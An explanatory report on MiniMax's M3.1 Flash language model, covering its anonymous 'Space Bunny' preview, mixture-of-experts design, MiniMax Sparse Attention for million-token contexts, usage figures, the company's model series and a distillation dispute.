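# MiniMax M3.1 Flash: the open-weight release of October 2026

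## What did MiniMax release in October 2026?

MiniMax M3.1 Flash is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It was made by MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. MiniMax opened the model to paying customers on 19 October 2026. Four days later it published the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model and run a private copy. M3.1 Flash follows M3, which MiniMax launched in June. A more capable version called Pro is due later, but the company has not given a date.

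Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. A page of English is several hundred tokens. Services bill by the token and rank models by how many tokens they process, so accounts of this release include many very large numbers.

### Space Bunny

M3.1 Flash first became available to the public under the name Space Bunny Alpha, at 14:48 UTC on 23 September 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to more than 500 models from over 80 providers through a single interface. OpenCode, a coding tool with its own menu of models, added it the same day as Space Bunny Free. Neither service named the maker or charged for use.

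OpenRouter calls this a "stealth model". According to its page for an earlier one, *Ox Alpha*, an outside company builds and operates the model and stays anonymous during a preview, while OpenRouter only passes requests along. (Ox Alpha turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai.) In *Space Bunny*, Blanco (2026) described the practice as a bet by the lab, which gets to see how people really react before it puts its name on the product. Users also take on some risk. Blanco pointed out that the two services offered the same free model on different terms. On OpenRouter, the unnamed provider could keep prompts and answers but not train on them, while OpenCode promised to retain nothing. This difference mattered to anyone sending a client's code to a company they could not identify.

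Many people sent it prompts anyway. Within three days Space Bunny had the highest daily token count on both services, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax即将发布新模型M3.1 Flash，官方认领Space Bunny*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Part of the appeal was that the model was free and could write code from a picture. For *AI圈杀出新顶流，神秘太空兔能用涂鸦做网站* (2026), reporters at the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 drew a crude sketch of a web page: a circle for a record, wavy lines for the description, a box with the word "buy", and an arrow beside the shopping bag to show which side it should slide in from. The model turned the sketch into a working site in under five minutes. It also turned a rougher floor plan of a record shop into a 3D page, where clicking a record pulled it off the shelf and clicking the listening station set it spinning on a turntable. The reporters chose which demonstrations to show,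 so these examples are little evidence of how often the model succeeds.

Testers found evidence linking the anonymous Space Bunny to MiniMax in its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, and different tokenizers cut the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Services report these counts to users, so a tester can send odd strings to an unknown model and compare its counts with those of known models. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026) reported one such test, in which Space Bunny's counts matched those of MiniMax's models on all 50 strings. Blanco cited another with 24 matches out of 24, but noted that such tests can identify only a model's family, not its version, because models in a family share a tokenizer. MiniMax narrowed the possibilities on 27 September by announcing a preview of M3.1 Flash, though it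 didn't mention any link to Space Bunny.

MiniMax confirmed its link to Space Bunny on the afternoon of 19 October, when its official account posted a short video captioned "Welcome back, Space Bunny". In its launch post that day, the company called Space Bunny an early version of M3.1 Flash. MiniMax has not said what it changed between September and October, so impressions of Space Bunny are only a loose guide to the released model.

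At launch, customers could use M3.1 Flash through MiniMax's API (the interface other software uses to call the model), a subscription called M Plan, and the company's desktop program, MiniMax Code. The weights were to follow "later". TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported that they went up on 23 October on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

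### What the model is

M3.1 Flash has about 428 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It accepts text, images and video as input, with prompts of up to a million tokens.

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers it learns in training. To write an answer, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which multiply and add it with the parameters to predict the next token. It repeats this process for each new token. In the simplest design, every pass uses every parameter. M3.1 Flash instead uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them.

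The predecessor M3 has 60 layers and 128 experts, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* documentation. M3.1 Flash has the same total size, so this example uses those numbers for illustration. Suppose the model is processing the word "bank" in "The bank raised its rates". In one layer, a component called the router gives each of the 128 experts a score for this token. It might keep the top four, say experts 7, 31, 90 and 112, and give them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 (the experts and weights are invented). Those four process the token, the layer adds up their results in those proportions, and the other 124 experts do nothing. For "raised", the router might pick 12, 31, 55 and 101. The next layer then selects experts separately for each token. M3.1 Flash also has a shared expert outside this selection, which processes every token.

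Training determines how work is divided among the experts, and the division seldom matches subjects a person would name, such as finance.

The design is appealing because the model uses only 23 billion of its 428 billion parameters, about 5%, for each token. It does roughly as much calculation per token as a model with 23 billion parameters in total, while drawing on a much larger set. It doesn't save memory, though. Nobody can tell in advance which experts the next token will need, so all 428 billion parameters must be kept available.

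The million tokens are the model's context window, the most it can take into account at once. That is very roughly 700,000 English words, enough for several long novels or a large body of code. The model relates tokens within the window through a step called attention. For each token, attention computes a "key", which works something like a label, and a "value", which holds the content to pass on. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the earlier keys, assigns each a weight, and blends the corresponding values according to those weights. This is how "rates" in the example sentence can draw on the earlier word "bank" to mean interest rates.

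Recomputing all those keys and values for each new token would be wasteful, so the software running the model stores them in a KV cache. The cache grows with every token in the conversation. In standard attention, the model must also reread the whole cache for each token it writes, and at a million tokens this becomes the main obstacle to running the model quickly. M3.1 Flash avoids much of this work by attending only to selected parts of the earlier text.

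OpenRouter and OpenCode both listed the Space Bunny preview with text-only output of up to 524,288 tokens. OpenRouter listed a context window of 1,000,000 tokens, and OpenCode listed 1,048,576. The larger number is two to the twentieth power, so OpenRouter probably rounded down the same limit.

The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning is part of its output. Riley (2026), in *MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash model, says it cuts AI agent costs*, reported that reasoning stays on for every request and that developers choose among five levels of effort, from Low to Max. In the preview, an application could hide the reasoning from its users, but the model still generated those tokens. OpenRouter set the effort to Max by default. A difference in speed between Space Bunny and another model could easily have come from their effort settings.

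MiniMax built the model mainly for agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading what comes back. The launch post names four areas of use:

- office work that runs across several business programs, in sales, finance or customer service for instance
- software development, including testing and repair
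- operating a computer through its screen
- cybersecurity, where the listed jobs include code auditing, penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weak points) and malware analysis

Riley noted that an agent often needs dozens of model calls to finish one job. MiniMax therefore focused its announcement on speed and cost. These repeated calls also matter when interpreting the usage figures below.

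### What a downloader gets

Open weights are a model's trained numbers, published for download. The Hugging Face download of M3.1 Flash includes all of them, along with guidance for running the model under SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to MiniMax, train it further on their own data, or convert it to another format. A third party, Unsloth, has already converted it for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on personal computers as well as servers. The converted copy, *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash-GGUF*, is tagged with MiniMax's own community licence, so use of the weights comes with conditions.

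Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026) lists training data or training code among what MiniMax published. Without them, people who download the model can study its behavior and modify it, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on. Open-weight models usually come without either, which is why many people object to calling them "open source", as the Chinese coverage calls this release.

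The download does not include MiniMax's hosted service. MiniMax says the model can reach more than 200 tokens per second in everyday use on its own system, with a median above 170, but a private copy on other hardware may be far slower. People who want neither MiniMax's service nor their own hardware can use another cloud provider. 凤凰网 named six cloud companies, including Together AI and Fireworks, as offering the model from the first day of the open release. It also listed ten makers of compatible chips, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

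### How much people used it

Several figures for the model's use are in circulation. They cover different periods and different places.

| Tokens | Period | What the figure covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 trillion | 24 September | Space Bunny on OpenCode | OpenCode data, in EconoTimes |
| 13.9 trillion | Week to 27 September | Space Bunny on OpenRouter | DoNews |
| Over 200 trillion | The whole anonymous run | Space Bunny, places not specified | MiniMax |
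| Over 100 trillion | First 72 hours after launch | M3.1 Flash, "real users" | MiniMax, in 凤凰网 |

The services' own September counts make it easier to judge MiniMax's figure of 200 trillion tokens. Space Bunny was on OpenRouter for only the last five days of that week, so it averaged around 3 trillion tokens a day there. Adding OpenCode's 6.8 trillion gives about 10 trillion a day, and at that rate it would take about three weeks to reach 200 trillion. The anonymous period lasted 26 days, so the total is believable if the preview stayed open for most of it. Blanco mentioned unofficial estimates that the free period would end around 30 September. If the whole preview had closed then, usage would have had to average more than 25 trillion tokens a day, which is hard to reconcile with the early counts.

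The 72-hour figure implies an even faster rate, about 33 trillion tokens a day. All the models on OpenRouter processed 146 trillion tokens in the week to 27 September, or 21 trillion a day. Most of the traffic after launch therefore probably ran through channels that no outside count covers, such as MiniMax's own API and apps.

These figures measure token usage, not the number of people or requests. EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026) makes this distinction about OpenCode's data, and it matters most with agents, which can use millions of tokens on one job for one user. If an agent works for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each one, the record ends up 100,000 tokens long. But the agent sends the whole record back to the model at every step, so the model's input totals 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000, or 2.55 million tokens. Much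 of that is text the service has already processed and can handle again with less computation. MiniMax does not say in its launch post whether the 200 trillion includes these repeated tokens.

Space Bunny was also free on both OpenRouter and OpenCode, and a free model attracts experiments and long, wasteful agent runs that few people would pay for. The free preview on OpenRouter had ended by launch, so the later 100 trillion figure may be better evidence of paid demand. How much better depends on what MiniMax means by "real users", because the reported figure does not separate paid use from any free use.

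## Where does the model fit in MiniMax's series of releases?

MiniMax released M3.1 Flash sixteen months into its M series of language models, and followed it about six weeks later with a much larger model, M4. The company has published the weights of every model in the series before M3.1 Flash. It loses money, and part of its business is selling access to the same models it gives away.

### The company

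Yan Junjie, a former executive at the Chinese computer-vision company SenseTime, founded MiniMax in Shanghai. Willison's *MiniMax M2 & Agent* (2025) dates the founding to December 2021, while systems-analysis.ru's profile *MiniMax* dates it to early 2022. The company began with chatbots that play characters. It still runs two such apps, Talkie for users abroad and Xingye for users in China, and also offers the Hailuo video generator and services for speech and music.

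MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026 and raised about US$619 million. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the shares rose 109% on the first day, to HK$345, and reached HK$680 in February after the release of the M2.5 model. They have since lost most of that value. On 3 December they were at HK$132.60, even after rising more than 19% that day, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*.

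MiniMax had revenue of US$79 million in 2025, more than 70% of it from international markets, and an adjusted net loss of US$250.9 million. In July 2026 it announced plans to raise another US$2.05 billion through new shares and convertible bonds. According to headlines listed beside 每经网's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026), the company also plans to list on a mainland Chinese exchange, and Yan gave up his salary in a July letter and pledged 1% in shares to support open-source development.

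MiniMax's reason for giving its models away despite those losses isn't obvious. Fortune (2025) argued that the free models could hurt OpenAI, because customers who get the same performance from them have less reason to pay OpenAI. By the same reasoning, they could also hurt MiniMax's own paid service, which competed with six cloud companies on the day the M3.1 Flash weights appeared.

MiniMax still has some advantages. Few customers own machines that can hold hundreds of billions of parameters, so most will rent access, and MiniMax can compete for them on speed and price. Its licences have become stricter since the first M model, which gives it some leverage over large commercial users. It also has not released the weights of most of its video, speech and music models, although it advertises the recent Music 3.0 as open-weight.

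### The models in order

Most of the figures below for models up to M3 come from systems-analysis.ru. Parameter counts are rounded.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window | Input | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 16 June 2025 | 456 billion | 46 billion | 1 million tokens | Text | Yes |
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion | About 200,000 | Text | Yes |
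| M2.1 | December 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion | About 200,000 | Text | Yes |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 230 billion | 10 billion | About 200,000 | Text | Yes |
| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 230 billion | 10 billion | About 200,000 | Text | Yes |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 1 million | Text, images, video | Yes, within a week |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 1 million | Text, images, video | Yes, after four days |
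| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 1 million | Text, images | Promised |

**M1** is MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, with further training to reason at length before answering. MiniMax kept the model's size and design and trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

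The attempts usually come from a slightly older copy of the model, since the model keeps changing while they are being collected. To correct for this, training weights each token by how much more likely the current model is to choose it than the older copy was. Suppose the older copy gave a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 30%. The token then counts three times as much, and enough tokens like that can destabilize training. Some earlier methods drop such a token from the update once its weight passes a limit, so the model learns nothing from it. MiniMax's method, CISPO, keeps the token but caps its weight (at two, say). MiniMax also used CISPO for M4.

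The reinforcement learning for M1 took about three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and MiniMax estimated the rental cost at US$534,700. That is roughly two dollars per chip-hour, which is plausible. The estimate covers only this last stage of training, not the earlier training of MiniMax-Text-01. Fortune's headline called M1 200 times cheaper to train than OpenAI's GPT-4. If that claim is based on MiniMax's estimate, it compares one stage of M1's training with all of GPT-4's.

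**M2** was a new design with half of M1's total parameters and almost four-fifths fewer active ones. M1 had 32 large experts and used two of them per token, whereas M2 has 256 small ones and uses eight. MiniMax wanted a model cheap enough for coding agents. TechNode (2025) reported that at launch MiniMax advertised twice the speed of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8% of the price. M2 went back to standard attention because MiniMax had found that it gave better and more predictable results, but the context window shrank from a million tokens to about 200,000.

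The three updates to M2 changed its training but not its size. M2.1 improved the model's tool use and its programming in a wider range of languages. For M2.5, MiniMax greatly expanded reinforcement learning in environments that run the model's code and score it by whether the program succeeds. For M2.7, it experimented with having the model help diagnose failures in its own training and revise the software that runs it as an agent.

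**M3** brought back the million-token window and added support for images and video. A new form of attention made the long window practical by processing only selected blocks of the earlier text. MiniMax trained M3 on text and images together from the start, whereas for its earlier vision model it had added vision to a finished language model. In the launch post, MiniMax called M3 the first open-weight model to combine leading coding ability, a million-token context and built-in handling of images and video.

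One demonstration from that post shows why the company wanted all that context. MiniMax asked M3 to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices on an Nvidia chip, and let it work alone for about 24 hours. M3 submitted 147 versions and made 1,959 tool calls, which add up to a very long record. The first version reached 7.6% of the chip's peak speed, and the best, the 145th, reached 71.3% after several long stretches without progress. MiniMax chose this example itself, and the task suits an agent because every attempt gets an exact score.

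M3's reputation later suffered, and Yan has since described it as a setback. At a company event on 6 December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), he said that MiniMax had narrowed its goals after M3, put the whole company to work on language models, and rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year. In *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, the reviewer 有机大橘子 (2026) called the M3 period the company's darkest hour. Both accounts date from the week of M4's launch, when a story of recovery suited the company, so they may exaggerate the low point. But benchmark results also suggest a low point, with M3 scoring 19 on one widely used index and M4 scoring 47.

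M3.1 Flash, which came between those two models, kept M3's size and aimed mainly at speed and cost.

### Disputes over training data

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make a small one behave more like a large one. The objection is to using a competitor's model without permission, because the copier gets some of the benefit of the competitor's research for the price of the queries.

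Outsiders can't easily check the charge without MiniMax's training data. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but that alone wouldn't prove much, because MiniMax has other reasons to use Claude. According to the notes to its M3 launch post, MiniMax ran many of its tests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used a Claude model to grade some of the results. The charge depends on what the prompts asked for and what MiniMax did with the answers.

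In describing its progress, MiniMax emphasizes reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. This could explain some of the gains, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can use both. The distillation accusation came eight months before M3.1 Flash, so it can't be evidence about how MiniMax trained that model.

In a separate dispute over MiniMax's other products, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have been suing the company since September 2025 for copyright infringement tied to its models, The Decoder reported.

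### Flash, Pro and M4

M3.1 Flash is quick, but it is the same size as M3, which fits the ".1" in its name. Many AI companies use "Flash" for a small, quick version of a larger model. MiniMax said in its launch post that it was exploring the balance between efficiency and capability with Flash, while a coming Pro model would push "the boundaries of intelligence". The name therefore describes MiniMax's aim, and buyers can infer little from it about the hardware they need.

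MiniMax has planned a Pro model since at least 26 August, when it discussed two future models, M3.1 and "M3 Pro", on its results call, according to 每经网. The company expected the Pro to have about 3 trillion parameters and to get more reinforcement learning and more training on long tasks. By 19 October, MiniMax was calling the upcoming model M3.1 Pro.

M4 came out on 3 December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, which the Chinese press rounds to three trillion, and MiniMax's announcement calls it the most intelligent model the company has ever trained. The size and the emphasis on reinforcement learning both match the August description of the Pro, so M4 is probably that model under a new name. MiniMax may have given it a new number because so much changed, including the attention design. A separate Pro could still appear, but the next model MiniMax has talked about is M4.1. Its head of developer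 relations, Ryan Lee, said on 5 December that M4.1 was already in development, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Lee promised that M4.1 would narrow the gap with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but would not promise that it would beat that model.

M4 has more than six times as many parameters as M3.1 Flash but uses only about three times as many per token, or 2.4% of its total compared with Flash's 5%. MiniMax says a shortage of computing power, particularly of the fast memory built into AI chips, shaped the design. M4 therefore keeps most of its stored keys and values on ordinary solid-state drives and only the most heavily used parts in fast memory. MiniMax also made M4 run on Chinese chips from Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip business.

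The same shortage helps explain why a company that wanted a smarter model put so much effort into a cheaper one. In reinforcement learning the model has to write out enormous numbers of attempts, so a model that needs less computing to run can get more of this training from the same supply of chips. MiniMax says that reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30–40% of its research computing. For M4 it used a fifth as much computing on reinforcement learning as on the initial training, and 有机大橘子 reported that MiniMax intends to raise this to half. At the December event Yan called extreme efficiency a precondition for advancing intelligence, not just a way to save money. MiniMax hasn't said how much of the work on M3.1 Flash carried over to M4, but the two models fit the same strategy.

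To show what M4 could do, MiniMax had it build a desktop web browser from an empty folder. 凤凰网科技 reported that the model worked for 24 hours, made more than 4,000 tool calls and wrote about 120,000 lines of code. M3 also worked for 24 hours in its kernel demonstration in June, but it made about half as many tool calls and had a much more narrowly defined goal. M4's 3D scenes and games impressed reporters who tried it before its release, but 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) found that it modelled human faces rather crudely.

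M4's weights were not available at launch. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary on its page *MiniMax-M4*, while 有机大橘子 ranks it joint first among open-source models. The labels differ because Artificial Analysis goes by what people can download now, while 有机大橘子 relies on MiniMax's promise to release the weights. The company plans to publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

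MiniMax has a good record on such promises. In June it said the M3 weights would follow within ten days, and NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* page dates their release to 7 June, six days after launch. For M3.1 Flash it said only that the weights would come "later", and it released them after four days. But neither launch post made the release depend on a safety evaluation. If the evaluators find a serious problem with M4, MiniMax will have to choose whether to delay the release, change the model or release the weights anyway.

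For now, M3.1 Flash is the newest MiniMax language model that people can download. It will probably stay useful after M4's weights come out, because M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, is too big for many of the machines that can hold M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion.

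## How does the model handle a million tokens of context?

In each layer, M3.1 Flash uses little computation to scan its whole million-token context for the passages most likely to matter, then runs ordinary attention on those passages alone. MiniMax introduced this method, called MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), with M3 and extended it to every layer in M3.1 Flash.

### Why long contexts are expensive

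Alongside each token's key and value, attention computes a third list of numbers called a query, which works like a search term. Comparing the query with the keys gives the weights for blending the values:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q* is a query, *k* a key, *v* a value, and *d* the length of each list, which is 128 in M3.1 Flash. The product of a query and a key is a score, and the exponentials and the division turn the scores into weights that add up to one. For three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the output *o* would be the three values mixed in those proportions.

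In prefill, the first of a model's two phases, the model reads the prompt and compares each token with every token before it. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons. A prompt of a million tokens is a thousand times longer but requires about 500 billion comparisons, a million times as many.

Each layer also runs many copies of this process in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries. With *H* query heads and *N* tokens, prefill takes about 2*HdN*² arithmetic operations per layer. In a model with M3's 60 layers and 23 billion active parameters, full attention with 64 query heads would take about a fifth as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at 10,000 tokens, and about 21 times as much at a million.

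In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Comparisons per token grow only in proportion to the context, but the chip has to fetch the whole KV cache from memory for each one. Chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch data, so in long contexts the speed of decode depends mostly on how many bytes the chip has to fetch.

Grouped-query attention (GQA), which many models use, reduces those bytes by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 64 query heads and four sets, 16 heads share each set. At one byte per number, a layer then stores 1,024 bytes per token (4 sets × 128 numbers × 2, for the key and the value) instead of 16,384. The model still compares every query with every earlier key, so prefill computation grows quadratically with context length.

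### How MSA chooses what to read

MSA keeps grouped-query attention and adds a selection step in front of it. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe the method in detail. Suppose a coding agent has a million tokens of code and history in its context and is about to call a function that someone defined 600,000 tokens earlier. In each layer, the model does the following:

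1. It divides the KV cache into blocks of 128 consecutive tokens, which makes 7,813 blocks in this case.
2. A small component called the indexer scores every earlier token. It keeps one short index key per token and computes one index query for each group of heads. The score comes from multiplying the two, as in ordinary attention.
3. Each block receives the highest score of any token in it, a step called max-pooling. If the function's name matches strongly, its block gets a high score even when the other 127 tokens are irrelevant.
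4. Each group of heads keeps the 16 blocks with the highest scores. One of the 16 places always goes to the newest block, so the model never loses the text immediately before the current token.
5. The heads in the group run exact attention, by the formula above, over the tokens in those blocks. That is at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 keys, however long the context is.

The model selects blocks again for every token, separately in each layer and each group of heads. In one layer, four groups could together cover up to 61 different blocks, or about 7,800 tokens. Lai and colleagues plotted the selections and found that all the groups picked nearby text and the first block but differed in which distant passages they added.

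MSA also keeps every block in memory, because the model may skip a block for one token and need it for the next. MSA therefore reduces how much the model reads but not how much it stores. At one byte per number, a million tokens of keys and values take up about 61 GB across 60 layers, and the index keys add another eighth. M3.1 Flash reduces this total by storing the cache in 4-bit numbers.

The indexer can't learn from the usual training signal, because choosing the top 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing step that the signal can't pass back through. Lai and colleagues instead trained the indexer to predict how the main attention would distribute its weight. For the first 40 billion tokens, the model ran full attention while the indexer learned to match it. They turned on the selection only after that.

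Lai and colleagues also had to stop the indexer's training signal from changing the rest of the model. In pilot runs where they didn't, training sometimes broke down within a few hundred steps, and even in the stable runs, scores on standard tests slowly fell. They think training had begun to simplify the model's attention patterns, because simpler patterns are easier for an indexer to predict.

Once selection is on, the indexer learns only from the blocks it picked, so nothing directly corrects it when it misses a useful one. Lai and colleagues checked for such misses in one of their models and found that the blocks the indexer picked accounted for most of the attention weight.

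### Reading each block once

Sparse attention can save a lot of arithmetic and still run slowly if the chip spends its time fetching scattered data. During prefill, taking the queries in order and fetching 16 blocks for each is simple, but it repeats many fetches because many queries select the same blocks. If 5,000 later tokens all select the block with the function definition, the chip would fetch that block 5,000 times.

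MiniMax reverses the order, an approach it calls "KV outer gather Q". The software fetches each block in turn, gathers all the queries that selected it, and processes them together. This gives each query up to 16 partial results from different blocks, which a second step merges into the same answer the formula would have given. Lai and colleagues estimate that the chip does about 85 operations for each byte it moves this way, compared with 16 in the obvious order. Processing the queries together also suits the matrix units in AI chips, which work best on large batches.

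This helps mainly in prefill, when thousands of queries are available at once. In decode, each conversation usually adds one token at a time, so there are few queries to gather.

### What the model reads at a million tokens

The saving in decode is easiest to see in a single layer. These figures are for generating one token after a context of 1,000,000 tokens. They use the byte counts that vLLM (2026) published with its support for M3.1 Flash, which assume one byte per number.

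| What the layer reads | Bytes per token | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention: all keys and values | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 MB |
| MSA: all index keys | 128 | 1,000,000 | 128 MB |
| MSA: selected keys and values | 1,024 | 2,048 | About 2 MB |

For each new token, MSA reads about 130 MB per layer, or 12.7% of what full attention reads. Over 60 layers, that is about 7.8 GB instead of 61 GB.

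Nearly all of the remaining traffic comes from the indexer, which has to scan the whole context. At two million tokens it would read 256 MB per layer, while the selected blocks would still take 2 MB. MSA's traffic therefore can't fall below an eighth of full attention's with these sizes. Selecting fewer blocks would barely help, since halving the number would save only 1 MB of the 130 MB.

During prefill, the work in MSA's main attention step grows more slowly than the square of the context length, because it compares each token with at most 2,048 keys. The indexer compares every token with every earlier one, so its work still grows with the square. It does much less work per comparison, because it uses four index queries per token where the main attention uses 64, and it doesn't blend any values. VentureBeat's description of MSA as "sub-quadratic" is therefore true only of the main attention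 step.

MSA saves nothing when the context is 2,048 tokens or shorter, because the 16 blocks cover all of it. The model then runs full attention plus the indexer.

### How MiniMax tested it

Lai and colleagues tested MSA on a model with 109 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion are active per token. It has 64 query heads and four sets of keys and values. They compared three versions, each trained on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video:

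- one with full attention throughout
- one that used MSA from the start, apart from the indexer's short warm-up
- one that they trained with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and then converted to MSA

At a million tokens, MSA needed 28.4 times less attention arithmetic per token than full attention, a figure calculated from the paper's formulas. For each token of context, full attention takes 16,384 operations and MSA's indexer takes 512, which limits the reduction to a factor of 32. Attention over the selected blocks adds further operations, lowering the factor to 28.4.

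The measured speedups on Nvidia's H800 chip were smaller, at 14.2 times for prefill and 7.6 times for decode. Prefill achieved only half of the theoretical saving because sorting the scores, gathering the queries and merging the results take time. The decode speedup is close to the maximum of 7.9 times for a layer that reads 12.7% as many bytes and is limited only by reading speed. Both speedups probably describe the attention step alone, since the test settings list only the heads and the selection budget. A complete model would gain less because MSA doesn't speed up the experts.

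The version that used MSA from the start did better than full attention on 24 of 30 benchmarks. The converted version did better on 14, worse on 15 and the same on one. Lai and colleagues conclude that MSA performs on a par with full attention.

Most of these benchmarks barely test the selection, though, because a typical exam question is much shorter than 2,048 tokens and the model can attend to all of it. Some of the gains with MSA are also suspiciously large. On VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages from images, the score rose from 55.6 to 68.4. It's hard to see why restricting attention would improve a model that much, and differences between two training runs could explain at least part of the gain. If so, a loss of one or two points on another test is also weak evidence that the selection does harm.

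The better evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, who tested the converted version with contexts of 128,000 tokens after it had been trained further on long texts.

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | MSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELMET, overall | 46.53 | 45.93 | −0.60 |
| HELMET, learning from examples in the prompt | 70.40 | 72.80 | +2.40 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved documents | 34.60 | 32.50 | −2.10 |
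| RULER, overall | 72.00 | 72.12 | +0.12 |
| RULER, finding several hidden facts | 96.63 | 98.87 | +2.24 |
| RULER, finding the most common words | 46.35 | 45.00 | −1.35 |
| RULER, answering questions | 47.80 | 46.80 | −1.00 |
| RULER, tracking variables | 97.80 | 96.80 | −1.00 |

The overall scores are almost equal, and the differences between tasks roughly fit the design. A hidden fact sits in one place, so the indexer only has to find the block that contains it. Finding the most common words in a long text, or ranking many documents against each other, requires evidence from all over the input, so a limit of 16 blocks should lower scores on those tasks. The losses are small enough that chance could account for them, but Lai and colleagues list closing "the residual long-context retrieval gap" as future work.

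In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Lai and colleagues varied the block size from 32 to 128 tokens while keeping the total number of selected tokens the same. As the blocks grew, the RULER score at 32,000 tokens fell from 66.1 to 65.3 and then to 64.6, while the score at 8,000 tokens rose slightly. They judged the effect small and chose 128-token blocks because larger blocks run faster.

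The biggest gap in the evidence is that MiniMax measured speed at a million tokens but quality only up to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, each group of heads attends to about one token in 64. At a million, it attends to about one in 500, and the indexer has eight times as many blocks to choose from. MSA may well maintain its quality at that length, but the results at 128,000 tokens don't establish that.

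### The claims for M3

MiniMax said in its M3 launch post that, at a million tokens, M3 needed a twentieth of the previous generation's computing per token and ran more than 9 times faster in prefill and more than 15 times faster in decode. Before the launch, VentureBeat had reported speedups of 9.7 and 15.6 times.

These numbers come from a different comparison than the similar ones in the MSA paper. Lai and colleagues changed only the attention, while the launch figures compare M3 with M2, an older model with fewer than half as many active parameters and a different number of layers. M2's context window was also too short to hold a million tokens.

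Sparse attention can't explain all of the 15-fold decode speedup. M3 kept full attention in three of its 60 layers, and by the arithmetic above it reads about a sixth as much as it would with full attention in every layer. That would make decode at most 6 times faster. The rest of the speedup must come from other differences between the two models or the software that ran them. The paper's figures are therefore a better measure of MSA itself.

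### Why MiniMax changed course twice

MSA is MiniMax's third approach to attention in two years. M1 mixed full attention with a form of linear attention. Linear attention folds each new token into a fixed-size summary instead of keeping a growing list of keys and values, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets. The drawback, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is that the model can no longer retrieve an individual earlier token.

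M2 then went back to full attention, which surprised people who had expected methods that use less compute to win. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained that the mixed design had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. The problem appeared only at a larger scale, where the model was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from different places, such as finding a supplier's name in one contract and then that supplier's payment terms in another.

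Sun also listed practical problems. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors, and MiniMax had serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning. It also wasn't clear how to combine linear attention with prefix caching, which lets a service reuse its work on text it has already processed. Agents depend heavily on prefix caching because they resend their whole record at every step.

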